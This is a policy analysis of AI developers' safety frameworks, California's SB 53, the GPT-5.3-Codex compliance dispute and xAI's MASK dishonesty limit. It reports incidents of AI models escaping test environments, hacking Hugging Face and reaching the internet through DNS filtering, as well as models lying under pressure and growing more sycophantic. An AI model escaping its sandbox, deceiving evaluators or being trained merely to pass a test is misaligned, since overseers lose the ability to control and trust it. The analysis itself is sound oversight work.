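A shared capability threshold disadvantages the leading developer most, whereas a speed limit protects its lead. Suppose one developer's best model scores 100 on an agreed scale and its nearest rival's scores 80. If a speed limit holds both to gains of 10 points a quarter, the scores after a year are 140 and 120, and the leader is still 20 points ahead. Now suppose there is no speed limit and both still gain 10 points a quarter, but the leader must stop at 120 and spend two quarters on safeguards. The rival reaches 120 just as the leader may start again. If the rival can copy the leader's safeguards, it may not have to stop for as long.

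Anthropic and OpenAI are both near the front of the industry, so a speed limit would protect them from any company that could otherwise grow faster. OpenAI's shared thresholds would burden the first developer to reach them more than the others. Commercial self-interest is therefore a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's plan than for a simple speed limit, unless the companies set the first threshold so high that it never constrains anyone. OpenAI hasn't proposed a figure, so nobody can tell whether it would be that high.

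Audits and evaluators take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.2% of it and one with revenue of $200 million pays 10%. Most American bills avoid this problem by covering only developers above a certain size, as did Anthropic's earlier proposal to legislators.

Critics have long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending rules to suit the companies that have to follow them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions the accusation and says that Anthropic supports well-considered regulation regardless. In November he went further, according to Stanton, and warned that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. His proposals would give outsiders a right to see inside Anthropic, which a company with much to hide would presumably resist.

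OpenAI replies that a company that holds back alone falls behind its competitors. It cites its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it says hurt it competitively. If several developers followed the same rules, each would know what its rivals had to do, and a real penalty for breaking them could resolve the prisoner's dilemma.

Neither company has to accept a speed limit or a shared threshold until others do or Congress acts, and the voluntary steps they have taken burden them much less than the limits they propose. It is also unclear whether the proposals aim to supply a template for law or to prevent one. Amodei asks for legislation, which fits the first aim better. An agreement among companies of the kind OpenAI describes could become the basis of a law. If every leading developer signed it, it could instead persuade officials that they didn't need a law,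 and Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect in that situation.

It is also unclear whether competition law allows rivals to agree to slow down. Maxwell and colleagues noted that American law forbids companies to agree on prices or sales, but that, as far as they knew, companies could still agree on how much pollution to clean up. They thought governments should allow such agreements because the agreements make beneficial self-regulation more likely. A joint limit on AI capabilities is harder to classify, because capability is much of what customers pay for. A statute would settle the question, so even a company that distrusts regulation has some reason to want one.

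### Federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is a separate matter despite the similar name. A company can support it while asking for strict national rules, or to end state rules and put little in their place.

The Trump administration has pursued the second course more than the first. CSIS records that Congress discussed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would override current and future state AI laws.

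Companies have also lobbied for federal pre-emption of state AI laws, though in different forms. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI proposed relief from state rules for developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the *New York Times* and called instead for a national transparency standard, which could then replace the state laws.

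A national rule saves companies the expense of following several sets of rules, even if it is just as strict as the rules it replaces. Suppose the strictest state law scores 7 points on the scale from the earlier example. A national law that also scores 7 saves a company only that expense, but one that scores 4 saves it another $12 million (3 × $4 million). When a company supports pre-emption, it is therefore important to know which national standard it would accept in exchange.

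Federal pre-emption could also weaken self-regulation. If campaigners could no longer turn to state legislatures, they would have to win in Congress, which would probably cost more. In the earlier table, raising the cost of organising from $8 million to $16 million cut the industry's voluntary strictness from 7.5 points to 3.5. The effect could go the other way if one national campaign cost less than many local ones. But campaigners have so far won laws in California and New York, while Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI.

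Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 alarmed the White House enough that it considered requiring developers to submit their most capable models for review. The order it issued in June instead lets companies voluntarily give the government early access. CSIS reports that the federal testing centre, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, also made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

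Lyon saw the same thing in American climate policy. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, gave it up after fierce resistance, and offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. He argued that such programmes do some good in the short run but encourage companies to fight the next proposal, because they expect an easy substitute if they defeat it. The programmes also give companies less reason to regulate themselves. An AI developer that saw the review become voluntary between April and June could reasonably expect resistance to the next compulsory version to bring another voluntary one.

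## What happens when the law enforces a company's own thresholds

Safety frameworks are still voluntary under federal law, but in California they have had legal force since 1 January 2026. A large developer there can break the law by failing to follow its own framework. This encourages companies to keep their commitments, but also to commit to less.

### The duties in Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The company can set those thresholds where it likes and doesn't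 have to make them measurable.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". It doesn't need approval, and the new version can be weaker. A company whose model is about to cross a threshold that triggers expensive safeguards can therefore raise the threshold and give its reasons afterwards.

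Other duties make a breach harder to hide. When a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless a statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the state Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it.

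The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have set penalties as a percentage of computing cost, according to the law firm ZwillGen. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a developer that spent $500 million on computing for a model would have risked a $50 million penalty.

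Nobody routinely checks that companies comply. A July 2025 version of the bill, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that without such audits, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

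### How a precise threshold becomes a liability

The earlier formula for a threshold's value to a company, V = B − qK, assumed that the company would meet its obligations once a model crossed. A company that counts only its own gains would break its promise whenever that was cheaper. If X is the cost of breaking it, then

V = B − q × (the smaller of K and X)

Suppose the obligations cost $100 million and the chance of crossing the threshold is 40%. A precise threshold earns the company $20 million in credit, and a vague one earns $10 million because outsiders trust it less. Without a law enforcing the threshold, breaking the precise promise costs $30 million in reputation. Breaking the vague one costs $7.5 million, because the company can dispute that it broke the promise.

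Suppose a law makes the framework binding, a court's finding that the company broke the law doubles the harm to its reputation, and the state wins only one in ten cases over a vague promise. All these figures are invented, and the table gives V in millions of dollars.

| | Precise threshold | Vague threshold | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Law with a $1 million fine | −4.4 | 6.7 | 0 |
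| Law with a $600 million fine | −20 | −17.3 | 0 |

Without a law, the company narrowly prefers the precise threshold. With a $1 million fine, it prefers the vague one, mainly because a court's finding would do extra harm to its reputation, rather than because of the fine itself. Without that extra harm, the precise threshold would still be slightly better, at 7.6 against 7. A $600 million fine would make the company keep a precise promise but not a vague one, and it would rather have made neither.

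Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts Anthropic's revenue early in 2026 at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, a 3% fine would be nearly $600 million. The fine is for breaking the Act, and companies sign the Code of Practice as one way of showing that they comply with it.

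The Code also limits how vague a company can be, because it requires measurable risk tiers, whereas Senate Bill 53 doesn't require measurable thresholds. A signatory still chooses where to put its tiers, so it can respond to the larger fine by setting those that trigger expensive requirements at capability levels its models are far from reaching.

xAI's response to the Californian law was to keep its numbers. The framework that xAI (2025) updated two days before the law took effect allows the release of a model only if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. The model must also answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI surrounded these figures with looser language, describing them as thresholds it "may utilize".

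An outsider can check a numerical limit in minutes. According to Gallagher, xAI published the same 50% limit on lying in August 2025 and a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI's decision to keep the limit suggests that companies don't always make their limits vaguer when the law enforces them, though a 50% limit is also easy to promise.

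### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the Californian law and other regulations. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, then at version 2.2, as a separate document, which it calls "our voluntary safety policy".

| Danger | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Two thresholds. Anthropic must add safeguards when a model crosses, and stop training comparable models if it can't secure them | Tiers of capability, with a description of how Anthropic approaches safeguards |
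| Hacking | No threshold; Anthropic was still assessing the danger | Tiers, as for weapons |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with obligations on security and misaligned models | Not among the dangers Anthropic lists |
| Sabotage and loss of control | No separate threshold | Tiers, as for weapons |
| Legal force in California | Voluntary | Anthropic must comply |

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of danger than its voluntary policy, which has never had a threshold for hacking. The framework includes hacking, probably because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without human supervision. But Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks companies' safety promises, calls the framework "significantly thinner" than the policy and says that it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers. She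 thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

Anthropic says the policy sets out what the company believes best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. That is a reasonable purpose for a second document. If every ambition in the policy could lead to a lawsuit, the company would write fewer of them, as in the invented example. A company operating under several laws also needs a document that covers the requirements of each, and the policy did not do this.

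When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that Senate Bill 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It did so openly and at length, but the law's rules on revising a framework did not apply because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary document.

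The voluntary policy may not be entirely outside the law, because Senate Bill 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. If Anthropic told the public it was following its policy when it knew it wasn't, the Attorney General could perhaps sue over the statement, even though the policy was voluntary.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

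OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, five weeks after the California law took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for hacking, but it couldn't rule this out and treated the model as High.

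OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the risk each capability level creates and the safeguards it requires. If OpenAI uses a model with High hacking ability on a large scale inside the company, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes.

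OpenAI argued that it didn't need the safeguards. The risk column's sentence about models that evade OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy.

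*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

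The framework's text mostly supports the critics. OpenAI limited the requirement to large-scale internal use, and in the same line it could have limited it to autonomous models. A separate table in the framework, on long-range autonomy, already calls for a misalignment report when a model has a High ability in any tracked category. If the entry under hacking applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little. In OpenAI's favour, the column's heading describes the safeguards as "guidelines", and the danger they address depends partly on autonomy.

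OpenAI's reading also required it to know whether the model was autonomous. It had no robust test for that and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. According to OpenAI's own system card, the US government's AI testing centre saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

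So OpenAI handled two similar doubts differently. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule it out, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't reliably measure it. This is partly justified, because the model had passed all the hacking tests, while OpenAI says the substitute tests showed no long-range autonomy. But OpenAI was more cautious about hacking, for which it had safeguards ready, than about long-range autonomy, for which it did not.

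If the note in the system card changed the framework, OpenAI may have been legally required to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. If the note only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had no further obligation. The company promised to make the meaning clearer in future versions, but it was still using the April 2025 text when it judged Astra in September.

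The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state had announced no penalty by September, when the Midas Project made further accusations. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. Nobody has shown that those safeguards would have prevented the escape.

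The September accusations concern a much clearer promise. OpenAI said in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, that it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it still regards as its foundation but which has no category for loss of control. It again said it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI seems to have followed the Preparedness Framework more closely than the one it wrote for regulators.

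### What ambiguity saves and what a breach costs

Under the critics' reading, OpenAI had to build stronger safeguards against misalignment, limit its staff's use of its best programming model, or break the law. All three would have been unwelcome while the company was trying to regain its lead in AI programming. The ambiguous wording let it carry on. The monitoring OpenAI described in August gives a rough idea of the expense it avoided in February. OpenAI estimated that monitoring costs 20% as much as the work monitored, so the imaginary company with a $1 billion computing bill would pay more than $16 million a month.

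The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is very small for a large AI developer. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year earns that much about every 26 minutes. On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI offered ten times that amount, $10 million, in free use of its models for cyber defence (Fortune, 2026). The statute doesn't define how to count violations, so the total fine could be higher. If each of the three models without a published tier counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

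The law can still influence a company through its reporting duties and whistleblower protections, which raise the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and through court judgments, which would be hard to dismiss as a critic's opinion. Ambiguity weakens both effects. OpenAI's actions in February were public, and the argument was about whether they counted as a breach. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode embarrassing because the law requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

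People often write unclear rules by accident, so the ambiguity doesn't prove a motive. OpenAI wrote this rule in April 2025, five months before the law passed, so it can't have chosen the wording to escape a penalty under that law. It has less excuse for leaving the wording unchanged after February.

### Who should write the standard

Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Foundation for American Innovation who has since joined OpenAI, thinks it is arguably a strength that the law does not prescribe standards. As Gallagher summarises his argument, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead instead. Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research gives this view some support, because a law that copied it in 2025 would have preserved a definition that the company dropped within a year.

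Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards but objects to leaving the job to the companies that have to meet them. She compares the problem to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. She also cites a proposal by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which governments would set the outcomes they want and licensed private bodies would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them. She doesn't think audits alone would help, because an auditor can only test a company against the standard as written.

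*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, defends Senate Bill 53 as a first step. It starts from the dilemma that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. It presents the law as a way to produce the evidence governments lack, since companies design their own safeguards and disclose the results while public bodies check the claims.

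On this view, the law's success depends on how California implements it, and the report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the open choices. This choice bears directly on the Codex dispute, because companies would lose much of the benefit of vague wording if the state required enough detail to settle whether a safeguard applies. The Carnegie report also recommends that California build its capacity for independent evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and the companies also now employ Ball, who was one of its advisers.

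The law mainly requires developers to report incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and it did not cover the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for the request, since it could expect tougher rules after the attack anyway and had already begun paying for stronger controls that its rivals might not have.

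California may stop relying on companies to write their own standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. Under the plan, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit how far AI systems develop their own successors. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on the plan. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide what becomes of it.

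A state baseline would stop companies from competing to promise the least, but a company that promised more could still be punished for falling short. If California punished breaches of both the baseline and a company's own stricter thresholds, a cautious lawyer would advise writing a framework that matched the baseline exactly. The state could avoid this by enforcing only the baseline and requiring companies to report publicly on anything beyond it, much as Anthropic now does with its voluntary policy.

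## Evidence that could tell the motives apart

A developer might raise a threshold because it has learned that a danger is smaller than it feared, or because its next model is about to cross the threshold. It could publish the same explanation in either case. Its motive is easier to see across several decisions, because a company trying to save money and one trying to reassure lawmakers react differently when costs fall, a rival changes its own threshold or a bill fails.

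### What to expect from each motive

The table describes companies with a single motive. Real companies have several, and their staff may disagree about which matters most.

| Motive | Headroom | When the threshold changes | If safeguards become cheaper | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest risk estimate | Varies with the harm expected from each danger, whatever the obligations cost | After new evidence about the danger, in either direction | The threshold stays where it is | Accepts outside checks that could go against the company |
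| Cost avoidance | Large where obligations are expensive, small where they are cheap | Upwards, as a model comes close | The threshold moves down | Opposes binding thresholds and large fines |
| Signalling | Small, so that outsiders see the company cross and respond | When reputation matters most, for example before a share sale | The company looks for a more expensive promise, because careless rivals can now afford the old one | Wants official recognition for what it already does |
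| Matching rivals | About the same as its rivals' | Soon after a rival's change | The company waits to see what rivals do | Favours a common minimum |
| Pre-empting law | Just small enough to reassure people | Downwards when a strict bill gains support, upwards when it fails | The company offers more only while lawmakers are pressing | Opposes the law and points to its own framework |

The most revealing evidence is probably how a company responds when safeguards get cheaper. Suppose the price of a filter falls by 90% and nobody learns anything new about the danger. A company that bases its threshold on an honest estimate of risk has no reason to move it. But in the earlier cost model, a company that counts only its own gains would switch from the high threshold to the low one when the cost fell from $100 million to $10 million.

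Something like this happened at Anthropic, which by early 2026 had cut the computing cost of its biology filters from about 24% of the cost of running a model to about 1%. A company that cared only about cost should then have lowered its biology thresholds, but in February Anthropic slightly raised the lower of its two. This is weak evidence against cost avoidance, because Anthropic was already applying that threshold's safeguards to its best models, so moving it would have changed its costs very little. The expensive requirement at the upper threshold was security, which had not become cheaper.

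An official with no commercial interest might also lower a threshold when filters improve, because better filters block legitimate research less often. The clearest test would be whether the company lowers its threshold when a cost that only it bears, such as the price of computing power, falls.

Lobbying can also distinguish the motives, especially when a company asks for something that would hurt it. A company that adopted voluntary rules to avoid legislation would want protection from lawsuits and from stricter state rules. Amodei asked for neither in his November essay. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it has complied with AI legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports him saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling",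 with states free to go further in most areas.

Those positions fit an honest estimate of risk much better than an attempt to pre-empt law. But a company risks little by publishing an essay before there is a bill to vote on. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023 and opposed a real bill a year later. The amendments a company requests once a bill is under consideration are better evidence, and companies often make those requests in letters that legislators publish.

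### How far one fact can shift the odds

A fact supports one motive over another only as far as it would be likelier under the first. Statisticians express this as a rule for updating odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the fact under motive A ÷ chance of the fact under motive B)

Suppose a company raises a threshold soon after a model nearly crosses it. To use invented figures, a company avoiding costs might do this 60% of the time. A company that is honestly learning might do it 30% of the time, because its staff examine the threshold most closely, and notice its faults, after a near-crossing. With these figures, the change doubles the odds that the company was avoiding costs rather than learning.

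Someone who started with even odds that the motive was cost avoidance should now put the probability at 67% (odds of 2 to 1). Someone who started at 20% (1 to 4) should move to 33% (1 to 2). In both cases, the evidence makes cost avoidance more likely but doesn't prove it.

The rule also applies if the company leaves the threshold alone after a near-crossing. The chance of this is 40% under cost avoidance and 70% under honest learning, so even odds of cost avoidance fall to about 0.57 to 1, or a probability of 36%. A company that keeps a threshold in place at an inconvenient moment therefore deserves a little credit.

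Several weak facts can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If the company also gave no reason for its revision, and that silence is twice as likely under cost avoidance, the odds double again, from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80%. Reaching 95% from even odds would take five such facts, because 95% requires odds of 19 to 1 and four facts give only 16 to 1. But if lawyers advise every company to say little about revisions, the silence is equally likely under both motives and the odds stay at 2 to 1.

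Facts about safety frameworks are often not independent. In February 2026 Anthropic merged its two thresholds for automated research and dropped the category of hacking. Both changes came in one rewrite, led by the same person for the same stated reasons, so whatever explains one probably explains much of the other. A critic who counted them as two suspicious changes would probably overstate the evidence.

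Comparing two motives can also mislead if a third explains the fact better. Suppose that cost avoidance, honest learning and matching rivals start out equally likely. A rival has just raised its own threshold, so a company that matches rivals would raise its threshold 80% of the time, compared with 60% for cost avoidance and 30% for honest learning. If the company does raise its threshold, the probability of matching rivals becomes 47%, cost avoidance 35% and honest learning 18%. The odds of cost avoidance against honest learning have doubled, but the probability of cost avoidance has risen only from 33% to 35%.

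Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, and there are too few companies and revisions to measure them well. Economists have had more success in industries where thousands of firms face the same threshold.

### Results just under a line

In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including a requirement to set up a works council to represent staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France there is a bulge just below 50 employees and a sudden drop at 50. From the shape of the bulge, they estimated that the laws burden firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

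Economists estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the line by looking at sizes well away from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the counts of firms with 30 to 40 and 60 to 70 employees lead us to expect 100 firms with 49 employees and 98 with 50. If we find 170 and 50, there are 70 more firms than expected just below the line and 48 fewer just above it. The law changes abruptly between the 49th employee and the 50th, while ordinary business conditions don't, so the law is the likely cause.

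Bunching below a threshold shows that firms respond to it, but not how. Some firms stop hiring, while others might hire contractors or misreport their headcount. Similarly, an AI developer whose results sit just below its own limit could have made its model safer or only improved the test score.

Banks are a closer parallel to AI developers, because regulators let many large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a bank that reports lower risk can hold less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) used records of individual German loans and found that the banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. With a gap that size, a bank that predicted 10 defaults among 1,000 similar loans would have seen 15 to 20.

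That gap alone could be an honest mistake, but the banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their reports implied. This test compares what a company tells its regulator with how it behaves when its own money is at stake, and it doesn't need a threshold or thousands of firms.

Outsiders could compare an AI developer's threshold verdicts with what it says and does elsewhere. If a company reported that a model was below its hacking threshold while its sales staff promised customers that the model could break into hardened systems, the two statements would be hard to reconcile. A company's insurance applications and the precautions it takes with its own staff could also conflict with its verdicts.

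### xAI's limit on lying

Few AI developers publish a limit precise enough for a bunching test, but xAI's August 2025 framework (xAI, 2025) required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. MASK uses neutral prompts to find out what a model believes, then prompts that pressure it to lie. An answer counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs were consistent and its answer under pressure contradicted them.

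| Model | Dishonesty on MASK | Distance from the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, on sale before xAI set the limit | 43% | 7 points below |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | 21.9 points above |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking, November 2025 | 46% | 4 points below |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking, November 2025 | 49% | 1 point below |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version of the test | 23 points below |

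xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives the 49% figure, along with results for Grok 4 and the Non-Thinking version. The 71.9% is Gallagher's figure. The Information separately reported, citing company documents, that Grok Code Fast 1 had violated the policy, and quoted Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI was "trying to do so quietly".

The coding model scored over xAI's limit, not bunched just below it, and xAI argued that the limit didn't apply. Cost avoidance explains this well, since applying the limit would have delayed a product. xAI's argument has some merit, because a programming assistant rarely has to resist pressure to lie about its beliefs. But xAI wrote its release limit with no exception for programming, and claimed one only when it needed it.

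The 49% is less suspicious than it looks, because MASK has only 1,000 questions and chance alone could move a score near 50% by about three points either way. Grok 4.1 Thinking's true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 52%, and it might have failed on a slightly different set of questions. xAI's rule required no safety margin, so a model with an even chance of failing could still go on sale.

Suppose that, without any steering, results close to the limit are equally likely to fall on either side. Two results would then both fall below it by chance one time in four, and five would all do so one time in 32. If a company steered its results so that 90% landed just below the limit, two out of two would land there 81% of the time and five out of five 59%. Two results just below the limit therefore multiply the odds of steering by about 3, and five multiply them by about 19. xAI has only two results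 near its limit, and they come from two versions of one model, so they are weaker evidence than two independent results.

A developer might also have a good reason for training a model until it passes. A limit on lying exists to make a company fix a model that lies too much. If a model scored 55% and xAI trained it to be more honest until it scored 49%, the limit worked as intended. xAI says that honesty training lowered Grok 4.1's rate. It is harder to tell whether the model became more honest in general or only on questions like those in MASK, which anyone can study in advance.

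The model card gives some reason for doubt. Grok 4.1 Thinking lied more often than Grok 4, at 49% against 43%. The rate of sycophancy, meaning giving way to a user's mistaken suggestion, rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for the Thinking version and 23% for the Non-Thinking one. The framework named sycophancy as a concern but set no limit for it. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), an automated audit found that Grok 4.1 went along with misuse in 33% of its chat scenarios, against 19% for Grok 4. So Grok 4.1 was worse on several kinds of behaviour, and lying, the one with a numerical limit, stopped just short of it. A company that trained only until its model passed would get this pattern, but so would a company that had bad luck with a few measures.

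xAI's other limit, of 1 in 20 on restricted science questions, left more room for interpretation. The filter on Grok 4.1 missed 3% of plain biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When testers added instructions designed to trick the system, the filter missed 20% and 12%. The model may still have refused some of the questions that got through, so these are not quite the rates the limit describes. But the framework did not say whether questions with such tricks counted, and that decision could easily determine whether a model passed.

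xAI has since removed the limit on lying. It was still in the framework's December 2025 version. The April 2026 system card reports 27% without mentioning a limit. The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no limit for MASK or any other numerical threshold. xAI now decides by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

A company that simply wanted to avoid costs would drop a limit when its models came close to it, but xAI's latest published score was 23 points away. That comparison is uncertain because xAI modified the test. The April card gives Grok 4 the same 43% as before, so either the changes made no difference to that model or xAI copied the old figure. xAI says the improvement over Grok 4 is "possibly" due to better instruction-following.

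The legal risk of a precise promise explains the timing better. xAI could ignore the number in August 2025, but the Attorney General could enforce it from January 2026, and xAI had removed it by the end of June. xAI may also have had innocent reasons. The June framework borrows much of its language from the European code of practice, so xAI may have rewritten the whole document to fit the code. Its staff may also have decided that a score on one test of lying is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Whatever the reason, nobody can now check whether results bunch below the threshold, because it no longer exists.

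### Holding back at a cost

Delaying a model is better evidence of a company's motives than revising a document, because the company gives something up. In Spence's terms, the delay is informative only if a careless company wouldn't have delayed too. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in the summer of 2026 and held back again in the autumn.

| Episode in 2026 | Length | Stated reason | Other explanations |
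|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks | Its models breached Hugging Face, and Astra might be Critical | Any company would have to close the hole, and governments were watching |
| Anthropic, August | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in July, one of them in a British government test | The same |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | The same, and ChatGPT kept running |
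| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | Better security for model weights and better alignment | A recent share sale, coming legislation, or a schedule that outsiders can't check |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the August pause as a shift of resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. A company in that position would want to look careful to investors and staff.

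Even a company with no concern for the public would probably stop a training process that was breaking into other people's computers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company would pause after such an incident 90% of the time and a self-interested one 70% of the time. Seeing a pause would then multiply the odds that the company is careful by only about 1.3.

The September pause is slightly more informative. A Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), describes OpenAI's test of an agent that looks up information. The agent exploited weak filtering in the system that translates website names into addresses to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

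OpenAI nevertheless stopped training and evaluating its newest models, along with internal use that involved tools. It also decided to begin a new training run with more safeguards instead of restarting the affected one, and so lost more than 11 days of work. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* dates the restart to 1 October, after OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the internet. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the original escape to a configuration error. A company that cared only about appearances could have fixed the error, kept the run and said little. But OpenAI had been caught in a much worse incident two months earlier, and hiding this one would have been risky.

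Anthropic's postponement is the strongest evidence of the four because nothing forced the company to delay. It had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said that no specific incident caused the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January, the Associated Press reported.

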